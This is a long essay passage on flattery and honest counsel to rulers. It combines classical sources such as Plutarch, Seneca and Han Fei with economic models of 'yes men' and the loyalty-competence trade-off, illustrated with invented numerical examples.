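Seneca also blames the way great men receive visitors. The politicians Gaius Gracchus and, later, Livius Drusus were the first at Rome to sort their followers into grades, seeing some in private, some in select company and the rest in a crowd. Seneca asks how a man can speak boldly when he slips in through a grudgingly opened door, waits his turn and says the same "Hail to you" that a stranger would. This obstacle would remain even if no one were vain, because a patron with thousands of followers has to ration his time, and a visitor who gets one minute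 is unlikely to use it to criticize him.

A ruler may even be wrong about who used to be honest with him. When the emperor Augustus banished his daughter for her sexual conduct, he made the scandal public in a rage and later regretted it. He used to say that none of it would have happened if Agrippa or Maecenas, his two great advisers, had been alive. Seneca sees no reason to think that either man usually told Augustus the truth, and expects that they would have hidden it like the others. He says that kings insult their living servants by praising dead ones, and call men honest once they no longer risk hearing the truth from them.

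Seneca's only evidence about Agrippa and Maecenas is his general view of courts, but he knew courts well. He was Nero's tutor and died on Nero's orders. His translator, Aubrey Stewart, also mentions Seneca's "outrageous flattery" of the emperor Claudius, whom Seneca ridiculed in a satire after Claudius died.

### A fair-minded boss and his yes-man

None of this quite explains why a ruler who wants the truth would favour people who agree with him. The economist Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, found a reason that doesn't depend on vanity. It applies wherever a boss has no objective measure of work, such as sales, and so judges it by his own opinion, which economists call subjective performance evaluation.

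*Why Yes Men*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the reasoning. A boss needs to estimate something, such as the best value for part of a design, and hires a worker to study it. The harder the worker studies, the more accurate the worker's estimate becomes. The boss wants to reward this effort. He also has a rougher estimate of his own.

Suppose that nobody will ever learn the true value. The boss can then check the worker's report only against his own estimate, so he pays more when the two are close. This is reasonable because a worker who has studied hard will on average come closer to the true value, and therefore to the boss's estimate of it, than one who has guessed.

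The scheme goes wrong when the worker can find out what the boss thinks. He then earns more by moving his report towards the boss's estimate, and he has a reason to study the boss rather than the question. If the boss checks workers against one another instead, they have the same reason to study each other, and they drift towards the common opinion.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, which keeps its workers honest but removes a means of making them work hard. The desire to conform is also likely to centralise decisions, presumably because there is less to gain from consulting people who mostly repeat what headquarters already believes. The waste occurs even when workers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average pay and don't mind if it varies. Timid workers might conform even more.

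### The cost of an echo

An example with invented numbers shows how much a ruler can lose in this way. A king must decide again and again between two courses, such as which of two passes to defend, and beforehand each is equally likely to be the right one. His hunch is right 60% of the time. His adviser studies the reports from the frontier, and this evidence is right 80% of the time. The two make their mistakes independently. If the adviser honestly reports his evidence, 100 decisions will on average turn out like this:

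| | King's hunch is right | King's hunch is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser agrees | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Adviser disagrees | 12 | 32 | 44 |

The honest adviser agrees with the king 56% of the time. A useless adviser who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time, so agreement is weak evidence of competence. If the king initially thinks a new adviser is as likely to be useless as competent, one agreement should raise his confidence that the adviser is competent to 53%, and one disagreement should lower it to 47%.

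Suppose the king now pays 100 gold coins each time the adviser agrees with him. As long as the adviser does not know the king's hunch, the reward does some good, because he can raise his average pay from 50 coins to 56 by studying the reports. But if he learns the hunch from the king's valet, he can raise his pay to 100 without reading them.

Once the adviser echoes the hunch, the advice is right only as often as the king is, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. The king loses the 44 honest disagreements, and the adviser would have been right in 32 of them, or 73%. The king may not notice, because the adviser now always agrees with him. When an honest adviser agreed with him, they were right 86% of the time. If the king mistakes the echo for a second opinion, he will be just as confident as he was then, but right only 60% of the time.

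The court can deteriorate even if no adviser changes his behaviour. Suppose the king keeps only the men who agree with him on three decisions in a row. About 18 of 100 honest and competent advisers would survive, compared with 12 or 13 of 100 who toss a coin and all of those who echo him. This example illustrates Plutarch's remark about Dion with numbers, and the king can produce this result without ill will towards anyone.

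Self-love, the ancient explanation, makes matters worse. Suppose that the king's hunches are still right 60% of the time but he believes they are right 90% of the time. When an adviser he knows to be competent contradicts him, he calculates that the man has only a 31% chance of being right, when the true chance is 73%. He therefore overrules every disagreement and is right 60% of the time, just as he would be if his adviser always agreed with him. He also judges newcomers who disagree more harshly, since one disagreement now lowers his confidence in a new man from 50% to 34%, instead of to 47%.

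### If the truth comes out later

The adviser has a better reason to be honest if events may prove him right. Suppose his evidence contradicts the king's hunch. The king will pay him for being right if the truth comes out, and the same sum for agreeing if it stays hidden. The truth comes out with probability *t*, and the adviser is right with probability *q*, which here is 73%.

An adviser who disagrees with the king is rewarded only if the truth comes out and he was right. If *t* is the chance that the truth comes out and *q* is the chance that he is right, the chance of both is *t* × *q*. An adviser who echoes the king is rewarded in every other case, so honesty is the better strategy only when *t* × *q* is more than one half. If *q* is 73%, the truth has to come out more than about 69% of the time.

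Even an adviser who is certain that the king is wrong gains by saying so only if the truth comes out more than half the time. He has more reason to keep quiet when the king has better judgement. If the king's hunch is right 75% of the time, an adviser who disagrees is right only 57% of the time, and the truth must come out in more than 87% of cases for him to benefit from honesty. The king can encourage honesty with money. If he pays three times as much for being proved right as for agreeing, the truth needs to come out only 42% of the time in the original example. However, the adviser must believe that the king will keep his word and will still be on the throne to pay.

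How often the truth comes out depends a good deal on the setting. *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men' (2001)*, in a journal of the free-market Austrian school, argues that the real yes-man problem is in government, because a firm run by yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a government faces no such automatic correction. The journal is partisan on this question, and the contrast is too sharp. Firms can survive bad decisions for years, and a king who loses a battle learns quite quickly that something was wrong with the advice he received. But many of a ruler's decisions are never clearly shown to be right or wrong. If he executes a suspected traitor and no revolt follows, he cannot tell whether the man was guilty.

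A ruler may try to compensate for poor feedback by watching his advisers more closely. The economist Prat finds that this can backfire. He distinguishes between knowing the consequences of an expert's action and knowing the action itself. Knowing the action can hurt the employer because the expert starts to conform, which worsens his conduct and makes it harder for the employer to tell good experts from bad ones. In the example, the king's record of who advised what would be useless once everyone echoed him, since the competent man and the coin-tosser would have given the same advice.

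Advisers may also delay bad news. A general who reports early that his campaign is failing gives the king a chance to save the army, but also a reason to recall him. Once recalled, he can no longer win the reward for victory, so he may prefer to keep quiet and hope. The king can get the warning by paying for it or by promising not to interfere, but such a promise makes the warning much less useful.

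### Can better terms or more advisers solve it?

In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute Prendergast's view that an employer has to choose between hard work and honesty. They describe an "integrity contract" under which the worker both works hard and reports truthfully, and the employer gets the best possible result. If they are right, yes-men come from badly designed rewards, and subjective evaluation doesn't make them inevitable.

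This objection is serious for a firm whose workers can go to court over their pay, but it helps a king's adviser much less. The adviser answers for his words to a king who is accountable to nobody for how he takes them. The king can promise to reward dissent and then lose his temper when he hears it. The film producer Samuel Goldwyn is supposed to have told his staff, after a string of flops, that he wanted to hear what was wrong with him and his studio, even if it cost them their jobs. He may well have sincerely wanted the criticism, but his staff would have remembered that it could get them fired.

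Hiring more advisers and letting them compete can also encourage flattery. Cummins and Nyman (2013) studied tournaments in which employees gather private information for an investment decision and the employer rewards them by rank. Competition can turn the employees into yes-men who agree too much with preconceived notions. Because of this danger, the employer may offer no prize at all, or the prize and the effort may rise above the efficient level. Paying each employee under a separate contract helps, and so does a closer connection between the uncertainties they face. Seneca had complained that a great man's friends compete in flattery. The tournament suggests that rivalry by itself doesn't produce candour because each adviser is trying to impress a judge who already has an opinion.

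The most obvious remedy in Prendergast's model is for the boss to hide his opinion until the worker has reported. In the example, this alone would bring the king back to 80%. But Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses who have yes-men make their views clear and let their subordinates talk freely to each other, which is hard to explain if they want independent estimates.

The post offers two reasons. A boss may need to show that he is dominant and has his people's full cooperation. He probably also has a boss of his own, who judges him in the same way, by comparing his opinion with those of the people around him. A manager whose whole staff disagrees with him looks like a fool, so he makes sure they know what to say while appearing to welcome dissent. His own superior may not look too closely, since exposing a fool would raise the question of who promoted him.

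Flattery can mislead a king even when it is meant for one of his officials. Suppose a governor tells his staff that the harvest will be good, and they all report the same to please him. The king seems to be getting the independent judgement of a dozen officials, but he is hearing one man's hunch. This can happen even if the king has never asked anyone to please him. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos model part of such a chain, in which a worker conforms to his manager's opinions and the manager may favour him for it. The firm that employs them both is in the king's position, because the flattery is directed at the manager below it.

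Models like these show that ordinary incentives can produce yes-men, but not how common yes-men are. One reader of the Overcoming Bias post replied that where he had worked, disagreeing with management was more fashionable, perhaps because engineers like to look cleverer than the people in suits.

### Sincere agreement and strategic dissent

Kim and Ryu (2003), in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, consider someone who receives an instruction that his own evidence contradicts. He has a good reason to follow it, because the instruction also contains information. If the king's hunch were right 90% of the time and the adviser's evidence only 80%, an honest adviser who knew this would accept the king's view whenever they clashed, and his constant agreement would look exactly like flattery. But if only the adviser knows how good his evidence is, he may defy the instruction to make others believe his evidence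 is very good. This "no-man" resembles the flatterers Plutarch worried about, who feigned frankness to pass as friends. A king who rewards dissent for its own sake will encourage both.

An adviser can also tell a ruler what the ruler will accept without wanting to please him. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker about several projects. The two have the same preferences, except that the adviser ignores the value the decision-maker would get from rejecting every project. When that value is moderate, the adviser leans towards projects that look better to the decision-maker, even when another project would be better for both.

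A minister who badly wants the king to build something might recommend a temple even though he knows an aqueduct is the best plan this year. The king thinks poorly of aqueducts, and if he heard that one was the best plan on offer, he would decide to keep his money. He will pay for a temple. The king therefore gets a worse building than he could have had, from a man who wanted nearly the same thing as he did. This minister would be hard to catch with Plutarch's tests, because he isn't after favour and his recommendation is sincere in the sense that he would rather have a temple than nothing.

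### Why a ruler may prefer a worse adviser

A ruler who is afraid of being overthrown may not want the most competent adviser he can find. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this problem in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (a vizier was a sultan's chief minister). The political scientist Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

Treason shows the trade-off most clearly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival offers the vizier a fortune every year to open the palace gates, and that in one year out of ten the sultan is weak enough for the plot to succeed. If the plot fails, the vizier is executed. A dull vizier cannot tell which years are weak, so he would face a nine in ten chance of execution if he accepted, and he stays loyal. An able vizier is no greedier, but he can recognize a weak year and accepts the offer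 in the first one. A sultan who employs him has about a one in three chance of lasting ten years.

The judgement that makes the able vizier's advice valuable also makes him dangerous. A secure sultan can accept that risk. If he is weak only one year in a hundred, he has about a 90% chance of lasting the decade even with the able man. An insecure sultan has good reason to choose the dull vizier and put up with worse advice, although he is the ruler with the most to fear from a bad decision. The example leaves out the plots an able vizier might uncover and the wars he might win, either of which could make the sultan safer with him than without him.

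Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, explains loyalty mainly by what a subordinate could get elsewhere. In his model, the subordinate repeatedly chooses how loyal to be, and the dictator's chance of survival depends on that choice. A talented subordinate who could expect a good post under the next ruler has less to lose if this one falls, so he is less loyal than a mediocre one who owes everything to the dictator.

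The two motives for keeping poor advisers reinforce each other. As at the Hellenistic courts, the man who depends most on the ruler also has the strongest reason to agree with him. An insecure ruler may therefore choose ministers because they depend on him, and then hear his own opinions repeated even when he sincerely asks for the truth.

These models are deliberately crude. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two inventors of the vizier model calls it a "toy model", like the simple picture of the atom taught in high-school physics. He thinks such models illustrate recent events well but are often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. Gehlbach, with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, has been working on a successor in which the dictator and his right-hand man deal with each other over a long period, and the right-hand man can try to replace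 the dictator in a coup.

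## How should a friend criticise someone with power over him?

Plutarch says that few people have the courage to be frank with a friend, and that most of those few do it badly because they mistake abuse for frankness. Clumsy criticism also helps the flatterer by driving people towards more pleasant company. An adviser who needlessly offends his king may therefore leave him worse advised.

The last third of Plutarch's essay gives rules for avoiding this. He writes about friends in general, but many of his examples involve kings. The rules below are in the order an adviser would need them.

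### Before speaking

The adviser should first get rid of any private grievance, because people mistake criticism for anger when the speaker is complaining on his own behalf. In the *Iliad*, Agamemnon will not put up with fairly moderate criticism from Achilles, whom he has wronged, but he accepts much harsher words from Odysseus, who speaks for the whole Greek army.

Plutarch thinks someone who feels neglected does better to speak up for another neglected person. When Plato was out of favour with Dionysius of Syracuse, he asked for an audience, and the tyrant expected a list of complaints. Plato instead asked whether Dionysius would leave unpunished a man who had sailed to Sicily to harm him but had found no opportunity. Dionysius said that one must punish even an enemy's intentions. Plato then asked about a man who had come to do Dionysius good but got no chance, meaning Aeschines, a follower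 of Socrates. Dionysius embraced Plato and treated Aeschines generously.

This rule is hard to follow at a court, where almost any advice affects the adviser's own position. A minister who opposes a war may be right and may also be the rival of the general who would command it. Then the best person to speak is whoever has least to gain, even if someone else thought of the objection first.

Next the adviser should ask whether the fault is serious enough to criticise. An adviser who constantly finds fault is like a doctor who uses up a strong and costly drug on trifling complaints. When a patient with an abscess on his liver showed the physician Philotimus a sore finger, Philotimus told him that the finger was not what mattered. Letting small faults pass also makes the listener readier to accept criticism of large ones. A flatterer who feigns frankness does the reverse, criticising trivial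 things such as a ruler's haircut while ignoring his cruelty.

The friend must also choose his moment. Plutarch rules out drinking parties, because wine makes people quick to anger and because he thinks it cowardly to say at table what one dared not say sober. The ruler himself often provides a better opening. Philip II of Macedon, who had quarrelled with his wife and son, once asked Demaratus of Corinth whether the Greeks were living in harmony. Demaratus replied that it was fine of him to ask, when his own house was full of strife. Another comes after a man's enemies have abused him, because he is then less proud. His friend should defend him in public and ask him in private what his enemies could say if he gave up the habit they attack.

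### Why success needs more criticism than failure

Plutarch says people most need frank friends when things are going well. He is answering a character in Euripides who asks why anyone needs friends at such times. Few people keep their judgement in good fortune, he argues, and the rest need others to supply it. When their luck turns, the disaster itself humbles them, and criticism only adds anger to grief. A sick man who is told that he brought it on himself by drinking will answer that he is busy making his will. The friend should help first and criticise later, as a nurse picks up a fallen child and cleans it before she scolds it.

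Plutarch gives a good and a bad example of how to treat people who have lost power. Demetrius of Phalerum, the statesman who recommended books on kingship, was living in exile at Thebes when he saw the philosopher Crates coming and expected a harsh lecture. Crates talked kindly about exile instead, and Demetrius said he was sorry that public business had kept him from knowing such a man. Euctus and Eulaeus, companions of King Perseus of Macedon, agreed with everything he did while he prospered. After the Romans defeated Perseus at Pydna in 168 BC, the two men reproached him for every mistake he had made, and he stabbed them both to death.

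Speaking early also has a practical advantage, because the king can still change his mind. But when all is going well, the adviser has no disaster to point to, and he may wait years for events to prove him right. He therefore has the least to gain from frankness when the king most needs it, which may be why so many people wait until a ruler has fallen to speak frankly to him.

The rule against criticising a friend in misfortune is also too strict when the friend is a ruler. A beaten king still has to decide whether to fight on or make terms, and he may repeat his mistake if nobody mentions it. Plutarch does allow an adviser to remind him briefly that he never approved of the plan and often argued against it, though the adviser can honestly say this only if he spoke up beforehand.

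### Choosing the words

Plutarch says a friend should criticise in private, because people who feel shamed in front of others defend the fault instead of dropping it. He thinks it is worst to expose a husband in front of his wife, a father in front of his children or a teacher in front of his pupils. He admits that the rule is easy to break. When Socrates scolded a friend at the table, Plato asked if it would have been better to say this in private, and Socrates replied that Plato could have said that in private too.

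Plutarch allows a friend to use wit but not mockery. When King Philip argued with a harper about how to play, the harper said he hoped the king would never be so unlucky as to know more about it than he did. The joke corrected Philip without humiliating him. Hiero, the ruler of Syracuse, invited the playwright Epicharmus to dinner a few days after killing some of his own friends. Epicharmus said that Hiero had not invited him the other day, when he sacrificed his friends. Plutarch thinks this was wrong, although the charge was much graver than bad harp-playing. On serious matters, he wants the friend to speak with an earnest face and voice and not to joke.

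The critic should include himself in the fault where he can. A Homeric hero asks a comrade how *we* have forgotten our courage, and Phoenix, trying to calm Achilles, tells him that he once came close to killing his own father in anger. Plutarch would have the critic begin with praise, as a smith softens iron in the fire before dipping it in cold water. The praise should compare the man with himself at his best, because if he hears his rivals praised instead, he will tell the critic to go to them.

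For a wrong already done, Plutarch recommends gentle words, such as "you forgot" rather than "you behaved shamefully". The critic should not press a man who denies his guilt, and may even suggest a better motive than the real one. To stop a wrong about to happen, he should be forceful and persistent, and may suggest a worse motive than the real one. In a play by Sophocles, for example, Odysseus responds to Achilles' threat to sail home from Troy by accusing him of fearing Hector. Afterwards the critic should stay and talk of other things, as surgeons bathe a wound after cutting, because a man left alone with his resentment is hard to win back.

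Both pieces of advice about motives look like tricks that Plutarch condemned in the flatterer. Offering a kind excuse gives a bad action a better name, and suggesting an ugly motive accuses a man of a fault he doesn't have, as Antony's friends did when they called him cold to Cleopatra. The friend's accusation differs from the flatterer's in what the listener does if he believes it. Antony became more devoted to Cleopatra, but the accusation against Achilles was meant to make him stay and fight. Similarly, saying "you forgot" still admits that the action was wrong, whereas calling a massacre "firmness" implies that nothing needs correcting.

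If a king wants to burn the villages that hid a deserter but has not yet signed the order, a minister whose nephew lives in one of them should ask a colleague to speak. The colleague sees the king alone, before dinner, and ignores the order's clumsy opening sentence. He says that "we" on the council let desertion go on too long, and recalls how the king once won over a rebel town by pardoning it. Then he says plainly that the order would burn the homes of people who hid nobody, and that the king must not sign it.

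If a king in full council is about to sign an order to burn a village, the rule that a minister should criticise him in private conflicts with the rule that he should speak in time to prevent harm. Plutarch does not rank the two rules. The minister could ask for a short adjournment. If the king refuses, the minister should speak at once, because the king will recover from hurt pride sooner than the village will recover from being burnt.

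### Four dead advisers

Plutarch's most striking evidence for such rules is the deaths of men who ignored them. When the tyrant Dionysius asked which bronze was best, Antiphon, a poet at his court, said it was the kind the Athenians had used for their statues of Harmodius and Aristogeiton, whom they honoured as tyrant-killers. Dionysius had him executed. Aristotle confirms in the *Rhetoric* that Dionysius executed a poet named Antiphon, but he doesn't mention this answer, and other ancient writers say that Antiphon had criticised the tyrant's tragedies. A similar remark about honouring tyrant-killers appears in a story about another dead adviser, Callisthenes, so it may have been a stock explanation of why a despot killed a clever Greek.

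Aristomenes was chief minister to the young Ptolemy V of Egypt around 200 BC. According to Plutarch, he woke the king, who had dozed off while receiving ambassadors. The king's flatterers pretended to be indignant and said that Aristomenes should have rebuked him privately instead of laying hands on him in front of so many people. Ptolemy sent Aristomenes a cup of poison. Plutarch himself advises friends to criticise in private, and the flatterers used that rule to turn the king against an honest adviser. Aristomenes could not have followed it, because the ambassadors were already watching the king sleep.

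Other accounts suggest the nap was at most a pretext. In Perseids' *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology*, the king governed fairly under Aristomenes' guidance but gradually drifted away from him and came under the influence of flatterers, who led him to get rid of his minister. The dictionary's editor, Smith, says Aristomenes had himself been a flatterer of Agathocles, who governed Egypt for a time earlier in the boy king's reign. Aristomenes wore a ring with Agathocles' portrait and named his daughter Agathocleia. He still seems to have become a good adviser, which counts against the view that flatterers and friends are two fixed kinds of men.

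Cleitus, a Macedonian officer who had once saved Alexander's life, quarrelled with him at a drinking party in 328 BC, and Alexander killed him with a spear. In Plutarch's opinion, the public humiliation angered Alexander more than the wine did. Cleitus broke both rules, so his death cannot show which of them mattered.

### Callisthenes and his legend

Callisthenes, a relative of Aristotle who went with Alexander as his historian, is the most famous of the four. According to legend, he spoke at a banquet against *proskynesis*, the Persian act of homage to a king, and died for it. *Court Intrigue and the Death of Callisthenes* (O'Sullivan 2019) shows that little of this is certain. In 327 BC some of the royal pages plotted to kill Alexander, who treated Callisthenes as their accomplice. Ancient writers disagree about whether Alexander had him tortured and hanged or kept him prisoner until he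 died of disease. Most of them knew of no evidence that he was guilty. Plutarch cites a letter, supposedly by Alexander, according to which the pages confessed under torture but said that nobody else knew of the plot.

Many historians doubt that the great debate took place. Chares, Alexander's chamberlain, described a smaller incident. At a private party the guests drank to Alexander, did *proskynesis* and received a kiss. Callisthenes skipped the homage while the king was talking to his friend Hephaestion, and Alexander learned of it only from another guest. Alexander refused him the kiss, and Callisthenes remarked that he would go away the poorer by a kiss. Chares was not an impartial witness, but O'Sullivan points out that nothing in his story suggests a final break between the two men.

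She blames rivals who kept the quarrel alive. Hephaestion claimed that Callisthenes had broken a promise to do homage. Hagnon and Lysimachus spread the rumour that Callisthenes meant to bring down a tyrant, which seemed more plausible once the pages' plot was discovered. Hagnon and Medius, whom Plutarch calls the chief flatterer, are known to have held commands only after Callisthenes was gone.

Alexander had also tempted Callisthenes into giving offence. *Alexander's friends and favorites*, an extract from Plutarch's life of the king, describes a supper at which Callisthenes praised the Macedonians so well that the guests stood up and threw him their garlands. Alexander said that it was easy to speak well on a good subject, and challenged him to tell the Macedonians their faults. Callisthenes did so, and lost the goodwill he had just won. The story reached Plutarch through the biographer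 Hermippus, who said that Callisthenes' reader, Stroebus, had told it to Aristotle. If it is true, the king's request for frankness did not protect Callisthenes.

Callisthenes was an odd hero of free speech. The historian Timaeus called him a flatterer who had encouraged Alexander to think himself divine. Philodemus, a later philosopher, wrote that he deified Alexander in his history but resisted paying him homage in person. Roman writers who lived under emperors made him a symbol because his situation resembled theirs. Curtius praised him as a champion of liberty, but Arrian thought such frankness improper in a king's subject.

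If O'Sullivan is right, better manners might have helped Callisthenes, but he also needed allies. He disliked drinking parties, made few powerful friends, and made quips that his enemies could use against him. Plutarch's rules cover what a critic says to the king, but they don't protect him from what others say in his absence.

Plutarch wanted the four deaths to prove more about tact than they do. They make it credible that public humiliation and jokes about killing tyrants are dangerous, but they do not show that gentleness works, because few anecdotes are told about advisers whose polite hints achieved nothing. Some rude men also survived. When Philip's soldiers caught the philosopher Diogenes in their camp, he told Philip that he had come to spy on the king's folly in gambling his kingdom and his life on a moment's throw of the dice. Plutarch calls this a good answer, though perhaps too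 strong.

### A patient and a dragon

Philodemus, an Epicurean who lived in Italy in the first century BC, wrote a treatise on frank criticism that survives in charred fragments from Herculaneum. He describes frankness as a form of medicine. The teacher judges the pupil's condition from uncertain signs, uses mild words with a sensitive pupil and harsher ones with a stubborn pupil, and tries again if the first treatment fails.

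Philodemus also had to explain how a philosopher could take a rich man's gifts without becoming his flatterer. Wurster, in *Reconciling Epicurean Friendship and Roman amicitia in the Works of Philodemus*, reads his explanation as a reply to the Roman stereotype of Greek philosophers as spongers. In her account, the wise man wins people over by teaching them rather than humouring them as a flatterer does. The wise man's rich friends give him presents, and he gives them ethical advice that will make them happier, including constant frank criticism.

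The medical model suits a pupil who has come for treatment, but a king usually hasn't, and he can dismiss the doctor. Philodemus himself asks why people of wealth and reputation take frankness worse than others.

Han Fei, a Chinese political thinker of the third century BC, assumes no friendship between adviser and ruler. In "The Difficulties of Persuasion" he says that knowing the ruler's mind and fitting your words to it is harder than having the knowledge, eloquence and nerve to speak out. If a ruler wants a noble reputation and you talk about profit, he will think you vulgar. If he claims to want a noble reputation but secretly wants profit, he will quietly use the same advice and publicly drop you.

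An adviser can be killed for giving the right answer. Duke Wu of Zheng planned to attack the state of Hu, so he married his daughter to its ruler. He then asked his ministers whom he should attack. One said Hu, and the duke executed him for proposing war on a brother state. Hu relaxed its guard, and Zheng conquered it. Plutarch's rules would not have saved this minister, who was answering a direct question and had guessed his master's real policy.

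Han Fei also explains why the same act can please a ruler one year and enrage him the next. Mizi Xia, a favourite of the ruler of Wei, once bit into a peach, found it sweet, and gave the rest to his lord. The ruler was touched that Mizi Xia had given up the pleasure of eating it. After Mizi Xia lost his looks and the ruler's affection, the ruler held it against him that the peach had been half-eaten. Han Fei compares a ruler to a dragon that a man can tame and ride, but that kills anyone who touches the reversed scales under its throat.

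Han Fei advises the critic to play up what the ruler is proud of and play down what he is ashamed of, until long trust makes it safe to speak plainly. The first stage is flattery, and only the plain speaking at the end could justify it. Han Fei died in prison in Qin in 233 BC, and the historian Sima Qian lamented that the man who had explained the difficulties of persuasion could not escape them himself.

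### Win his favour first, or stay away?

In Book IV of Castiglione's *The Book of the Courtier*, one of the speakers, Ottaviano Fregoso, argues that a courtier should use his music, dancing and skill at arms to win the prince's favour, so that he can tell him the truth and oppose him when he means to do wrong. Ottaviano compares this to smearing the rim of a cup with something sweet so that a sick child will drink the medicine, and calls it a wholesome deception. As a warning, he cites Callisthenes, who told Alexander the plain truth without any courtiership, lost his life and did Alexander no good.

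On O'Sullivan's account, Ottaviano has misread that death, but Ottaviano's proposal also has a separate weakness. The courtier builds up favour so that he can tell the prince one unwelcome truth. The more favour he has, the more he stands to lose by speaking, and he can always decide that the time is not yet right. Plutarch wants friends to speak while things are going well, which leaves less excuse for delay. Ottaviano does set a limit by saying that a courtier should leave a prince who is beyond correction.

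In Book I of *Utopia*, Thomas More's characters argue about whether to serve a king at all. One of them, also named More, urges Raphael Hythloday, a learned traveller, to advise a king. Raphael asks him to imagine the French king's council planning to seize Italian territory, and asks how they would take it if he stood up and told the king to stay at home and look after the kingdom he had. More admits that they would not take it well.

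More replies that Raphael is lecturing when he should be acting a part. More compares this to walking on during a comedy in a philosopher's costume and reciting Seneca's speech to Nero from a tragedy. An adviser should not quit because he cannot control the outcome, just as a sailor does not abandon ship because he cannot control the winds. He should work indirectly and, where he cannot make things good, make them as little bad as possible.

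Raphael answers that courts do not allow this. A councillor must openly approve the worst decisions, and if he praises them faintly, the others will take him for a spy or traitor. His colleagues will either corrupt him or use his good name to cover what they do. Raphael had already described how hangers-on at Cardinal Morton's table scorned his ideas about punishing thieves, then praised them as soon as the cardinal said they might be worth trying.

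In Thomas More's *Utopia*, Hythloday and the character More are each right about a different kind of court. The indirect approach that the character More recommends works only where an adviser may keep silent and a slightly less harmful decision is possible. More himself joined Henry VIII's service soon after writing the book. He later resigned as chancellor and tried to avoid both approving and attacking the king's break with Rome. Henry would not accept his silence and had him executed in 1535.

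### When does tact become flattery?

Seneca wrote *On Clemency* in about AD 55 or 56 for his pupil Nero, who was then around eighteen. He offers the book as a mirror in which the emperor can see himself. He has Nero reflect that he holds the power of life and death over all mankind, yet avoids shedding the blood of even the humblest. He then credits Nero with innocence, a glory that no earlier emperor had won.

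In *On Mercy*, Seneca praised Nero for never having shed innocent blood. Most scholars think he wrote it after early 55, when, according to Tacitus, Nero poisoned his stepbrother Britannicus. If both are right, Nero was already a murderer when Seneca praised him.

Seneca knew that his praise of Nero might look like flattery. When the prefect Burrus pressed Nero to sign a death warrant for two brigands, Nero said he wished he had never learned to write. Seneca dwells on this remark, but says he would rather offend with the truth than please by flattery. He explains that he repeats it so that Nero's mercy, now an untrained impulse, may grow into a settled decision. The denial proves nothing, since a flatterer would say the same, but the explanation describes a real method, because a young man who has heard everyone admire his mercy may find it embarrassing to be cruel.

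The book also contains advice Nero might not have enjoyed. It reminds him that Augustus, at a similar age, had hidden daggers under his friends' clothes, and that he later did better by pardoning a conspirator. It observes that frequent punishment makes crimes more frequent, citing the executions ordered by Nero's adoptive father, Claudius. It also warns that cruel rulers face poison or the sword, sometimes from their own guards. But all these criticisms are of other people, so Nero could agree with the whole book without learning that his tutor thought he had done anything wrong.

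After he delivered a panegyric to Archduke Philip of Burgundy in 1504, Erasmus defended the method by arguing that the most effective way to correct a prince is to show him a model of a good one under the appearance of praise. A ruler who won't sit through a sermon will listen to compliments, notice where he falls short of them, and feel ashamed. But Erasmus was uneasy about it, and told his friend John Colet that he had never written anything more unwillingly, because he did not see how to write a panegyric without flattery.

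Praising a prince for virtues he lacks corrects him only if he notices the gap between the praise and his conduct, and by Plutarch's account self-love stops him from noticing. A modest prince can see that the praise describes an ideal he has not reached. A vain prince needs correcting more, but the praise is likelier to harm him because he thinks it describes him already. Since the same words can have either effect, a reader cannot tell from a panegyric alone whether its author was teaching or flattering.

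How an adviser uses praise is better evidence of whether he is a flatterer than the praise itself. After a tactful conversation, the king should be able to say what his adviser wants him to change. Plutarch's critic passes this test because his praise leads up to "these actions are unworthy of you". If the king misses a hint, a tactful adviser repeats it more plainly, and he sets himself a deadline for being understood, such as the day the king signs the order. A flatterer's hints, by contrast, never get plainer. The praise should also stop when the conduct that earned it stops.

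The last check is whether the adviser will endorse the ruler's wrongdoing. When Nero had his mother killed in 59, he sent the Senate a letter accusing her of plotting against him. Tacitus says people blamed Seneca for writing it.

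## What did the advice books tell rulers to do about flatterers?

Plutarch's rules for critics leave the risk with the adviser, who has to choose his moment and his words and may still be killed. The mirrors for princes address the ruler, who can reduce that risk because he decides whom he listens to, how he asks, and what happens to someone who gives him an unwelcome answer.

Isocrates, in *To Nicocles*, explains why kings need more help with flatterers than other people do. A private citizen has to earn his living and obey the laws. He learns maxims from the poets, his friends may rebuke him, and his enemies may attack his faults. A king loses nearly all of this when he takes power. Most of his subjects never meet him, and those who do want his favour. Isocrates adds that the people who bring kings robes and gold are really selling, and do it more skilfully than shopkeepers, and he offers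 Nicocles advice as his own gift.

### Who may speak freely?

Isocrates tells the young king to treat people who criticise his mistakes as his most faithful friends, and to let those with good judgement speak freely, so that he has someone to turn to when he is in doubt. This permission makes honesty less dangerous for them, and limiting it to them means the king doesn't have to listen to everyone else.

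Isocrates tells the king to find these people by listening to what a man says about a particular situation or, failing that, about general questions. Philosophers disagree about how to train the mind, but they agree that an educated man should be able to deliberate and decide, so the king should use that standard and stay out of their quarrels. He should also listen to what his courtiers say about each other, and use it to judge both the speaker and the man being described. False accusers should get the same punishment as wrongdoers. This would discourage the secret slander that Plutarch blamed for the deaths of Alexander's honest friends, but it might also silence a man who rightly suspects a colleague but can't prove it.

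A king can withdraw permission to speak frankly as easily as he grants it. Isocrates also doubts that most people want honest company. He says they praise those who admonish them but spend their time with people who share their faults, just as they call Hesiod a fine counsellor but would rather watch the worst comedy. He tells Nicocles that a king should not follow their example.

The English churchman John of Salisbury wanted rulers to put up with criticism from anybody. He thought a ruler should endure an enemy's insults, correct a friend who is mistaken, and listen to a friend who has something to teach him. The third book of his *Policraticus* deals with flattery and is included in the partial English translation *Frivolities of Courtiers and Footprints of Philosophers*. John compares the flatterer to a cataract over the eye and says he also blocks the ears.

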